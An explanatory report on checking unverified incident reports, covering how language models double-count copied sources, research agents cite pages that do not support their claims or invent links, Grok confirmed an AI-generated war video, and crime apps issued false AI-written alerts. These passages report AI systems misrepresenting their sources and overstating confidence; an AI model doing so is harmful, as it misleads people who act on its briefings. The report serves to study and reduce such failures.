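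A table listing each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction, worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 (42% accepted) and Flash (49%), but made no difference for phi4. A false note saying the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any of the four models. However, Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found, as Schuster and colleagues did, that even unauthenticated source labels influence models. Information about sources should therefore come from records that the system can check.

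The experimenters in this test knew which reports were copies because they had made the copies themselves. A manager can't attach a note saying which reports are copies until someone has worked out who copied whom.

### Newer models

The four models are small or from an earlier generation, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence of how a product built on a model from late 2026 would perform. Two studies tested newer models on related problems, but neither repeated the test with invented people.

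One medical trial can produce several papers. Under the Cochrane Handbook, a manual for reviewing medical evidence, reviewers should link papers from the same study. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 using such papers. For a claim about the migraine drug erenumab, the researchers gave the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE and asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial. It correctly chose the paper about a trial called ARISE in all ten attempts. In separate runs, the researchers added a later STRIVE paper to the evidence and asked for an overall assessment. The model marked the later paper as independent corroboration all five times.

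The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a group of kidney drugs. GPT-5.5 recognised literal repeats in every run. It could also identify the shared trial when asked directly, but it didn't use that knowledge when weighing the evidence. In two further cases, the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine evidence by trial. The error rate fell from four runs in five to zero, and the model still gave credit to the independent trial. Two of the small open models tested made the error in every run even with these instructions.

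These are only a handful of medical claims, and repeated runs on the same claim do not add new cases. Still, the results suggest that even when a model correctly answers whether reports share a source, a security team should not assume that the model's overall assessment takes this into account.

Shao and colleagues tested only the arithmetic of combining reports. Each of their 2,976 cases had a hidden fact and two sources, with three reports from each source, and every report was right 65% of the time. They told the models how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so each case had an exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 came within a tenth of a percentage point of that answer in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three complete copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports rather than one. GPT-6 Luna, which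 ran without a reasoning step, stayed too close to the starting probability.

The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source, which discards evidence unless the later reports are copies. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly. When the reports were independent, this added error equal to about a third of the error that no method could have avoided. Haiku 5.5 also got worse with independent reports, but it improved with copies because the instruction offset its overcounting.

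"Count each source once" is therefore not a safe default for every model or set of reports. If the system records only the office, two employees there share a source label, even though they may have watched the street from different windows. A milder note did almost no harm to any of the four models. The note stated that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the models should avoid both overcounting and undercounting.

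Even for the strongest models, this test is very different from the market example. When the researchers described the dependence in words and withheld the numbers, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came that close to the exact answer in only 319 and 435 of 998 cases, respectively. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because the models no longer had all the information needed to calculate the exact answer. The manager usually has even less information, since she doesn't know which reports depend on others.

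### Showing the model one report from each chain

If a model can't be trusted to discount copied reports, software can remove them before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this in a system that keeps learning from the news, where a judge model decides which claims the system may learn. Their software grouped each report with any copies of it and showed the judge only the earliest report in each group.

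The most realistic version used 15,084 real news articles with true and false claims inserted. Each false claim appeared either in an original article and at least ten copies or rewrites, or in two sources that had coordinated. The table gives the share of claims the judge accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
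| False, in word-for-word or near-copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, reworded by AI | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two coordinated sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The first row makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had used the same software to find those chains. In a simulation using the error rate measured on edited reprints, phi4 still accepted 33% of the copied false claims. In the same simulation, acceptance fell from 63% to 47% for Gemini Pro and from 75% to 65% for Gemini Flash. Flash improved the least because it usually accepted a claim after a single report.

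Removing copies slightly reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted, but it reduced Llama 3.2's share by about ten percentage points. Copies had also made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims, so without them it was less likely to accept any claim. In a security feed, the true claims it no longer accepted could include reports of real attacks. The judge's input was also limited to the outlet's name and the sentence containing the claim, without the details an analyst would use.

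In the simulation, simple counting did worse than a judge. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied false claim but only a quarter of the true ones, since most true claims had fewer reports. Requiring two separate chains can also fail, because the software missed 8% of the edited copies, and each missed copy looked like a new source. The chance of missing at least one copy is about 57% with ten copies (1 − 0.92¹⁰) and about 92% with thirty, so someone can defeat this rule by posting a rumour more often.

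### Copies in new words

Text matching fails when a language model rewords the copy. Metales and colleagues had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite 200 articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The text-matching software traced 92% of reprints with ordinary newsroom edits back to their originals, but none of the 600 rewrites. The software compares five-word sequences, and changing one word alters every sequence that contains it, so a thorough rewrite leaves almost nothing to match. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) cites work by Lee and Kim that found the same weakness in retrieval-augmented generation, where passages with varied wording got past near-duplicate filters and created false corroboration.

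A rewrite usually keeps the names and numbers, while a reporter who investigates for herself tends to find new ones. The entity-novelty test uses this difference. It extracts the names, places, dates, amounts and quotations from both reports and calculates:

novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one ÷ all items in the later report

A later report's score is the share of its items that don't appear in the first report, and a score below 0.4 means it counts as a copy. Suppose the first article mentions the central market, Tuesday and the city police. A rewrite with the same three items scores 0. A second reporter's article mentions the central market and Tuesday, but also a restaurant, its owner and a nearby street. Three of the five items are new, so the article scores 0.6 and counts as a separate source.

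The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs that the researchers had labelled as independent reports of the same event. When they told phi4 to add invented names and quotes, the test caught 74% of the rewrites. A much simpler measure, which compares the words in two articles and gives rare words more weight, separated plain rewrites from independent reports about as well as the test did.

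The test works less well on ordinary journalism. It detected only 11 of 63 pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, such as an agency story or press release. Journalists often add a local name or a figure to borrowed material, which makes it look original. The test also compares items rather than statements, so it does not distinguish "the minister confirmed the attack" from "the minister denied the attack".

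The opposite error, treating an independent report as a copy, could be worse in the first minutes of an incident. If one person posts "armed men at the central market" and a second eyewitness posts "shooting at the central market", the second post would score 0 because it contains no new name or number, and the software would hide it as a copy. The researchers tested the method on news articles, so its error rate on posts this short is unknown. A security team could reduce the risk by having the software group suspected copies under the first report and keep them visible.

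### Sources that coordinate

Removing copies did nothing to stop false claims that two sources had agreed on. Suppose two people arrange by private message to falsely report gunmen at the market, and each writes a post with different wording, details and photos. Software that looks for copying won't catch them, because neither post was copied from the other. 99% of such claims passed the rule that required two separate chains.

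Metales and colleagues suggest evidence from outside the article that can help identify copying, such as agency credits, records of who owns each outlet, publication times, and shared errors or quotes. Two accounts created on the same day, or two reports that misspell the restaurant's name in the same unusual way, deserve suspicion. The correct name appearing in both reports is not a sign of copying, because anyone standing outside the restaurant could read it.

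Shared errors are harder to use as a sign of dependence when nobody knows the truth yet. Some methods estimate which answer is true, look for sources that share false answers, and give those sources less weight. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) points out that this becomes circular when most of the sources are dependent. If eight coordinated accounts report gunmen and two honest ones report a gas explosion, the method accepts the gunmen report as true and treats the honest accounts as sharing an error. The paper's own method avoids estimating the truth first by using records of where answers came from, or patterns of agreement between sources. Neither would expose two accounts that have no history and hide their contact with each other.

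### Asking several models

Asking several AI systems and taking the majority answer may not avoid these problems, because systems that search the same web may find the same post. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents read one shared feed. Acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% under majority voting, and also when a judge model that could read the original material reviewed the agents' conclusions.

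Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. Agreement among the three best systems on the market may therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement among three independent sources.

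The analyst can make the same error herself. If she reads the first post, suspects an attack and then asks an assistant that has read the same post, its agreement adds very little. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect and shows that the overlap makes the AI's answer less informative and that the person counts the shared evidence twice. In two experiments with a mock social media site, reported in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, people who had seen only a few claims gave similar weight to repetition by one source and agreement between several. They gave more weight to independent agreement as the number of claims grew. A manager with three reports at half past two has also seen only a few claims.

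### Who saw it, and how do they know?

An analyst can often use one phone call to settle a question that comparing texts cannot. The earlier advice to call the guard at the office door assumed that he would look outside. But if the manager asks him, "Has there been an attack at the market?", he may say yes because he has read the first post on his phone. Her fourth source would then be someone she trusts repeating the first.

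She should ask him what he has seen and heard before telling him what she has read. If he says that there are gunmen, she can ask how he knows. If his cousin told him, she can call the cousin. If he says he heard shots, he has first-hand evidence of a noise but has inferred that it was gunfire. She can then ask how many bangs he heard, where they came from and whether people are running.

The same questions work for an article or an official statement. She can ask the news site whether its reporter was at the market, and ask the police spokesman whether officers have reached the scene or the police are repeating what callers told them. In the outbreak example, a health agency would ask the nurse whether she examined the patients herself or heard about them from a neighbouring clinic.

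Some people won't say where they were standing, and a liar can make up a place. But a made-up place gives the manager something to check. If a man says he watched the gunmen from the café opposite the market gate, she can ask the guard whether there is a café there and whether it was open.

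## Tracing a summary back to its sources

At twenty to three, head office asks the manager what is happening. Her software condenses the afternoon's reports into a one-page briefing, with a link after each sentence. The briefing is quicker to read than the reports, but it doesn't show at a glance who reported what, or when.

Provenance is the record of where a statement came from, who issued it and when. A statement is grounded if it follows from the material that the model worked from. A grounded statement can still be false, so the manager has three separate questions to ask about her briefing:

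- Does it cover the right topics?
- Does each statement follow from the source it cites?
- Is that source right?

Suppose the briefing contains the sentence "Gunmen attacked the central market at about ten past two", with a link to the first post. The sentence is false, because the cause was a gas cylinder, even though it follows from the post and covers what happened, where and when, as a briefing should. "One unconfirmed post reports gunmen at the central market" would have been true and equally well supported by the post.

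### Situation reports written from social media

During a disaster, humanitarian organisations publish situation reports, dated documents that set out needs, actions, gaps and key figures so that others can coordinate their response. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) compared 121 professional reports with 261 drafts by two DeepSeek language models. They covered Cyclone Idai in 2019, Hurricanes Irma and Maria and the Puebla earthquake in 2017, and the Kerala floods in 2018. The models wrote each draft from at most 400 English-language tweets posted on a single day.

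To measure coverage, Kumar had a model list the kinds of information in 56 professional reports on Idai, then settled on 15 topics, such as casualties, displacement, access and funding. Another model judged whether each report covered each topic fully (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). A report's score is its average across the topics.

With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the best group of drafts on Idai scored 0.827 and the professional reports scored 0.821. The difference is not statistically significant (95% interval from −0.049 to 0.059).

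This is weak evidence that the drafts matched the professionals even on coverage. Three other judges scored the professional reports on Idai above every group of drafts. The best group also had an advantage, because its prompt listed the 15 topics as headings to use. The judges read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which cut off the end of 30 of the 56 professional reports on Idai. When Gemini read 12 long reports from three of the disasters in full, their scores rose by an average of 0.056, about nine times the drafts' lead.

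The drafts did much worse on figures. For Idai, Irma and Maria, the three disasters with the most professional reports to compare, they reproduced only 5.4% to 11.0% of the figures in official reports from the same day. In all 12 combinations of disaster and judge, they also stated their date, issuer and authority less often than the professional reports did.

Some provenance details are missing from a summary because they were missing from the input. A tweet about a flood does not include the report's number or the name of the agency that will publish it. A template can add both, but the manager's software can't add the time the information refers to in the same way, because a briefing generated at 14:40 may rest entirely on what someone saw at 14:10.

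### The source ceiling

Most of the official figures were missing from the drafts because they were missing from the tweets. Kumar's software searched all of the day's tweets in the collection for each official figure and found matching numbers for only 14.3% to 19.6% of the figures on the three main disasters. A summary cannot recover information that its sources lack, a limit called the source ceiling. A better model could have supplied the other figures only by remembering them from training or by making them up.

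By the same method, 85% to 90% of the figures in the drafts matched a number in the tweets, so the drafts seem to have repeated the tweets' figures fairly faithfully. Only about 15% of the drafts' figures also appeared in the official report for the day. The rest are unverified, but not necessarily false.

The software counted any identical number as a match, so 12 deaths in an official report could match 12 closed roads in a tweet. Kumar checked samples by hand. Of 25 matches between drafts and tweets, 24 were real, but only 4 of 25 matches between official figures and tweets were. The software had also missed 5 of 50 official figures that were in the tweets after all. If these error rates held for all the figures, about 11% of the official figures were in the tweets. The samples were small, but this estimate suggests that the tweets contained fewer official figures than the raw matches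 imply. The 5.4% to 11.0% also comes from exact number matching, so coincidences may have inflated it.

The ceiling applies to this collection, not to social media as a whole. The collection holds about 77,000 tweets selected from about 24 million, all in English, although Idai hit Mozambique, where the official language is Portuguese. Both models that wrote the drafts came from one developer. Kumar worked alone, approving the topics and later checking the judges' coverage scores by hand. No relief team tried out the drafts.

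The manager can check whether her sources limit the briefing's accuracy by asking which of them could know the number of injured. A hospital, the ambulance service or the police might know it. If her feed includes none of them, a more expensive model won't help. Kumar suggests connecting drafting tools to the channels that official figures come from, and using social media to flag places and needs that someone should check.

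Buyers should also be wary of scores that measure how closely a draft resembles a professional report. For all three main disasters, the drafts with better coverage scored lower on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning. Length partly explains this for Idai, because longer drafts covered more topics and scored lower on similarity. Kumar instead suggests running the tool on a past emergency and comparing its figures with the official reports from the same days.

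### Missing, wrong and non-supporting citations

A citation is missing if the reader has nothing to open. It is wrong if the link leads to a page that never existed or to a different source from the one named in the text. It is non-supporting if the page is real but does not contain the statement, even if it covers the right subject. A reader can spot a missing citation at once and a dead link with one click, but has to read the page to find out whether it supports the statement.

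All three problems appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and significant inaccuracies in 20%. The sourcing problems affected 72% of Gemini's answers and 15% to 24% of each other assistant's.

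Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also produced plausible links to pages that did not exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed its articles. Gemini credited the Canadian broadcaster CBC with an account of what had caused fires in Los Angeles, but none of the answer's five links led to CBC. ChatGPT gave detailed figures for China's exports, many of which were in neither of the sources it cited. The Finnish broadcaster Yle calls such references "ceremonial citations".

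Perplexity once mistook a lack of information for a denial, an error that would be especially dangerous in a security briefing. It found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Similarly, if a police website had no notice about the market, an AI summary could say "police report no attack".

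Assistants also had trouble with figures that changed. Almost half of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, even not counting sourcing problems. Yle's journalists noticed that assistants often combined articles published at different times. A briefing could likewise combine a 14:30 report of "two injured" with a 14:50 report of "five injured" and cite both correctly.

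The ratings have some weaknesses. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have encouraged Gemini to name a broadcaster without using its material. The journalists were also judging how the assistants treated their own employers' work. The answers date from May and June 2025, and newer assistants may do better. The BBC found that the share of answers with any significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% since its own test about six months earlier.

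*When fluency outpaces provenance* describes tests with SourceCheckup, a system that checks whether cited sources support the statements in medical answers. In these tests too, some answers with valid links were not fully supported by their sources, even when the model had retrieved documents before answering.

### What a link checker can fix

Software can easily test whether a link works. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) followed the links produced by ten models and research agents. If a page did not load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of links failed to load, and 3% to 13% of all links were probably invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had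 the highest rates and also supplied the most links, about 113 per question.

In a separate test with questions written by experts, medicine was among the worst subjects. On healthcare questions, 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed to load, compared with 7% for GPT-5.1 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When Rao and colleagues let these three models check and replace their own links, the share of links that failed to load fell below 1% for each model. GPT-5.1 improved the most, from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the checker but kept proposing links that it had already flagged as invented. Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors left the status of 10% to 20% of the links unclear.

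The archive test works less well for breaking news. The Wayback Machine misses many pages, so a real post that its author deleted after ten minutes would look like an invented one. The manager's software should immediately save a copy of each passage it reads.

### Working links that do not support the statement

Fixing the links leaves the larger problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. They then fetched each cited page and had a language model judge whether it was on the right topic and whether it supported the statement. Five of the models show the pattern:

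| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Statements that the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The last column is called factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports each statement. A true statement fails if the page does not contain it. Errors that also appear on the page are counted as accurate, so the sentence about gunmen at the market would have passed.

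More research made the models' citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed. With only two searches, though, the manager might miss the one independent witness. Her software could search widely and then write each statement from one or two passages.

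The percentages in the table are less certain than they appear. The method applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so it may have counted some statements against pages that nobody had cited for them. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. They report using 130 questions, but every model's completion rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which better fits 30 questions per model.

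### Where the trail breaks

A research agent often divides its work among several components. One summarises pages, another combines the summaries into notes, and a third writes the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone. They tested three open systems by comparing each component's output with its input to trace errors to the component that introduced them.

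Suppose the notes on the market contain two statements with sources, "police have closed the street" from the police website and "smoke is coming from a restaurant" from the news site. They also contain "two people are in hospital", with no source. The final component can then make four kinds of mistake:

- **Hallucination**: it writes that three people are in hospital.
- **Reliance on uncited input**: it repeats that two people are in hospital, which nobody can trace.
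- **Uncited output**: it reports that police have closed the street but drops the link.
- **Insufficient citations**: it reports both the closure and the smoke but cites only the police.

Components that summarised one page at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 1% to 15% of the sentences tested. In a system called AI-Q, a component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of sentences. AI-Q's last component introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of these errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, in which the statement followed from the input but could not be fully traced to its source.

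This suggests that the manager's software should carry the original passages through to the end. Hirsch and colleagues gave the final component raw passages instead of notes and told it not to use uncited information. These changes raised the share of statements with supporting citations by five percentage points. The gain was modest, and the method is imprecise, since its labels matched people's labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

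### Scoring a report against its evidence

A system can also check a report before anyone reads it. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, do this for cyberattacks that move through a company's network in stages. Their earlier software watches the network, records which programs open which files and connections, estimates the stage of the attack and chooses a response. DeepFaith turns these outputs into labelled text fields, and a language model (Llama 2 13B) writes a short report from them. The system then splits the report into individual claims and calculates:

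faithfulness = claims that match the evidence ÷ all claims in the report

If the score is below 0.8, the system has the model write the report again. In the researchers' worked example, an intruder steals passwords from one computer and uses them to run commands on a database server. The software puts the probability that the intruder is spreading from machine to machine at 78% and recommends isolating the affected computer from the network. The report scores 0.83, so the system accepts it.

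A report with six claims would score 0.83 if one had no support. All claims count equally, so the score would be the same whether the unsupported claim was a minor detail or the name of the computer to isolate. The score also ignores omissions, so a report that leaves out a second infected computer can still score 1.

In tests with simulated attacks, DeepFaith averaged 0.92, compared with 0.68 for the same model without the structured evidence and the checks. It still averaged 0.86 with the final check switched off, so most of the gain came from organising the evidence and instructing the model to stick to it. But the scoring may be too strict in places, because a simple template that copies the evidence into fixed sentences scored only 0.72 when it should score close to 1.

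Phan and colleagues compare the report with the output of their own detection software, so the check cannot show that the evidence is true. If the software mistook an administrator's routine maintenance commands for an attack, a report that an intruder had reached the server would still match the evidence. A report based on logs that an intruder had altered would match too. Rewriting the report could not correct either error, because the model would receive the same evidence. An analyst would have to ask the administrator what he was doing, or look at records from a device that the intruder could not have reached.

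A good report can make checking easier. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) derives criteria for good reports from 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. One criterion is that a report should state its assumptions and constraints explicitly. For example, an analyst can see that an estimate needs checking if the report states "the software estimates a 78% chance that an intruder is spreading through the network", but not if it states only "an intruder is spreading through the network".

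### When a source turns out to be wrong

Provenance becomes most useful when the police announce at five past three that a gas cylinder exploded. If the software has stored the source of each statement, the manager can find every sentence in the briefing that is based on the first post, including the one about gunmen and perhaps a recommendation to keep staff away from the windows.

A search for the post's address will miss sentences that cite the news site, even if the news site took its story from the post. The software therefore has to store any known links between sources as well. It also needs to record who received the briefing, because head office may already have copied the sentence about gunmen into its own report, citing the manager's briefing as the source.

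## Deciding which unconfirmed reports need attention

A manager can rarely trace every report to its source before deciding which one to deal with first. The order should depend on how likely a report is to be true, how much harm would follow if it is true and nobody acts, and how soon it will be too late to act. Suppose that at four o'clock on another afternoon she has these three signals, with her own rough guesses at how likely they are:

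| Signal | Posts or messages | Chance it is true | Harm to her staff if she ignores it | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb at a stadium across the city | 900 | 5% | None, because nobody on her staff is near it | Unclear |
| Flood on the road to the office | 40 | 70% | Moderate, since staff could be stranded overnight | Until noon tomorrow |
| Armed men without uniforms stopping cars on the staff bus route | 1 | 30% | Severe | 15 minutes, when the bus leaves |

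Software that ranks reports by number of posts would put the stadium first and the bus last, even if all 900 posts repeat a single rumour. Ranking by alarming language would probably give the same order, because the stadium posts mention carnage, while the bus driver wrote only "checkpoint again, different guys". Ranking by novelty would not help either, because a bomb at the stadium would be unusual, while the software has logged a checkpoint on that road every week.

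She should deal with the bus first. The flood is the most likely of the three, but she loses nothing by leaving it for an hour. She can leave the stadium to the police unless she learns that a colleague has gone to the match.

The number of reports can still be a clue. If many people who were at the stadium each described a blast, a bomb would become more likely. But this would change only the first of her three judgements, and would not affect how close her staff are to the stadium.

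### When to act on an unverified report

Once she has chosen a report, she has to decide whether to act before anyone confirms it. Let p be the chance that the report is true, C_false the cost of acting on a false report, and C_miss the loss from ignoring a true one. If she acts, her expected loss is (1 − p) × C_false. If she ignores the report, it is p × C_miss. Acting is better when:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

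Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (C_false + C_miss) > C_false, so she should act when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If acting on a false report causes a loss of 1 and ignoring a true one causes a loss of 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The 9% in the earlier example comes from losses of 1 and 10.

Each action has its own threshold, which is how likely a threat must be to justify that action. Holding the bus for ten minutes causes little disruption, so a 30% chance of an armed checkpoint is far more than enough to justify it. Suppose that flying all the staff out of the country would cost 30 and prevent a loss of 50. The threshold would be 30/80, or 37.5%, so the same report would not justify flying them out.

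C_miss should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If keeping everyone at the office already prevents 30 of the 50, flying them out would prevent only the other 20, so the threshold for flying them out rises to 60%. A minor precaution can therefore be worth taking on an unverified signal and also weaken the case for a more drastic one.

The formula also assumes that she must either act now or not act at all. Often she can wait, and a two-minute call to the driver may settle the question. Waiting makes sense if the call is likely to change her decision and the delay adds little harm. She has time to call if the bus leaves in fifteen minutes, but not if someone is shooting in the lobby.

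The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose a tool gives a 10% chance to reports that are true only 1% of the time. With costs of 1 and 50, she would act on all of them. Acting on 1,000 such reports would cost 990, while ignoring them would cost 500. The opposite error is worse. If the tool gives a 1% chance to reports that are true 10% of the time, she would ignore them all. Ignoring 1,000 of these reports would cost 5,000, while acting on them would cost 900.

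Errors like these are hard to notice near a 2% threshold. Out of 50 reports rated at 2%, about one should turn out to be true. If two do, a security team would need hundreds of past reports with known outcomes to tell whether the tool is wrong or the extra one was due to chance.

A language model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots how urgently people with psychiatric symptoms needed help and how confident they were in each answer. Of the 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were "high". The chatbots ranked 23 emergencies too low, and their confidence was "high" for all of them. A reviewer who checked only the answers with lower confidence would have missed all 23.

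### Asking a chatbot during a war

In June 2025, while Israel and Iran were exchanging strikes, many users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, which posts and videos were genuine. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined the answers. The lab collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. Another language model classified nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

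An AI-generated video of a ruined airport, which its uploader presented as Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, got more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 answers. Before X displayed a correction under the post, 31% of Grok's answers confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Another 3% accepted the damage as real but placed it at a different airport.

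Grok's answers contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Its reply to the uploader himself was that the video was probably fabricated. Other answers reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Someone who asked only once could not have told from the answer that the next person might get the opposite one.

The correction came from a community note, a comment that X users write to add context to a post. The note appeared by 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok cited the note 67 times to explain that the video was not authentic, though some of its later answers still treated the video as real. Grok's answers improved mostly because people had checked the video, so a manager should not count the note and Grok's answer as two sources.

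Grok could also give wrong answers based on accurate news. When users asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it several times identified the video as real, relying on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were factual, but they could not establish that the video was genuine.

Grok did better on a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently replied that it could not verify the claim. The post spreading the rumour had more than four million views, and its author had already published the same claim as an April Fool's joke.

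The 31% is one chatbot's share of wrong confirmations for one video in mid-2025, not a general error rate. The view counts are for the posts, not Grok's answers. Michigan Public (2025) reports that chatbot companies had not shared data on how often people use chatbots to follow current events. In a Reuters Institute survey covering dozens of countries, about 7% of people used AI to get news.

Grok's record was still mixed a year later. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly, citing professional fact-checkers. ASL19 studied replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation. Those replies are a poor basis for estimating Grok's error rate, because Grok may do better when a fact-checker has already covered the claim.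 In the first hour of an attack, there is usually no fact-check to cite.

### False alerts from police radio

Grok answers people who ask, but some apps send out reports that nobody requested. The American app CrimeRadar monitors police radio, turns the speech into text and uses AI to summarise possible incidents on a map. In December 2025, the BBC reported several false or inaccurate CrimeRadar alerts from the previous three months, according to Athol Daily News. More followed in 2026, including one at a primary school that Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message terrifying parents and kids* describes. Some of them began with a few misheard words:

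| On the radio | In the app's version | Place |
|---|---|---|
| "Shop with a Cop", a charity event | "shot with the cop" | Bend, Oregon |
| "show me out at" | "shooting at" | Mount Vernon Elementary School, Missouri |
| A person's name | "shooter at Town Hall" | Orange, Massachusetts |

The alert caused panic among the parents of the school's roughly 320 pupils. CrimeRadar apologised and explained the transcription error. In Orange, the report spread to social media, and the police chief of the neighbouring town phoned to ask about a shooting that had not happened.

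Citizen, another crime app, made a similar mistake when its AI turned "motor vehicle accident" into "murder vehicle accident". Three sources in 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* said the app published such alerts before anyone had reviewed them.

Other false reports came from combining messages. In December 2025, CrimeRadar reported that someone had shot a teenager in downtown Columbia, Missouri. It attributed the shooting to dispatches from three counties outside the Columbia police's jurisdiction, according to KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025). A reader might mistake dispatches from three counties for three confirmations of the shooting. The police chief issued a correction the same night.

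In Waco, Texas, an app merged a police training exercise on a secondary radio channel with traffic on the main one, and reported that an officer had been injured in a shooting. In KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*, a retired police lieutenant points out that scanner traffic is only a first report. Even a perfect transcript of the exercise would not have been evidence of a real shooting, and officers often pass on what frightened or mistaken witnesses have told them.

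Sorting these reports by severity makes the problem worse. As with any filter for rare events, false reports of shootings can outnumber real ones, so a ranking that puts shootings first also puts these mistakes first. One way to catch them is to listen to the original audio, which CrimeRadar provides. In the Bend case, the recording was murky but clear enough to make out the right words.

It is hard to know how many people saw any one of these alerts, because download counts only show how many people an alert could have reached. Cowboy State Daily's *AI Dispatch App Reports Man Killed At Gillette Apartments* (2026) puts CrimeRadar's Android downloads at an estimated 4.6 million. In November 2026, the app sent a false alert about a possible homicide in Gillette, Wyoming, at a time and place where deputies had arrested a woman on an outstanding warrant. A sheriff's lieutenant knew of nobody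 but the newspaper who had contacted his office about it.

CrimeRadar removes a report automatically if enough users mark it as wrong, and its staff update or remove a report if a public safety agency points out a discrepancy. The company also says that people review particularly sensitive reports, such as those about children. But no users gave feedback on the report about Orange's town hall, the police didn't complain about it, and it wasn't escalated as a high-stakes incident. It apparently expired because the app shows only reports from the last two weeks. Removing a report doesn't correct the copies on Facebook.

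These cases don't show what share of the alerts are false, because police and journalists have more reason to write about the failures. Some alerts are mostly correct. In Greenfield, Massachusetts, the app's account of a man with a bread knife in a shop matched what the police knew, except that it gave the time as 6:32 p.m. instead of 9:32 p.m. The three-hour difference between Pacific and Eastern time may explain the error. A manager reading the alert at 9:40 p.m. could have concluded that the danger was long over.

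### Ranking a real emergency too low

People eventually notice a false alert because nothing happens, but when a tool puts a real danger near the bottom of the list, the error may stay hidden until someone is hurt. The best measurements of this error come from tests of medical triage, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care. The test writers decide in advance how urgent each case is, so they can count the emergencies that a tool ranks too low.

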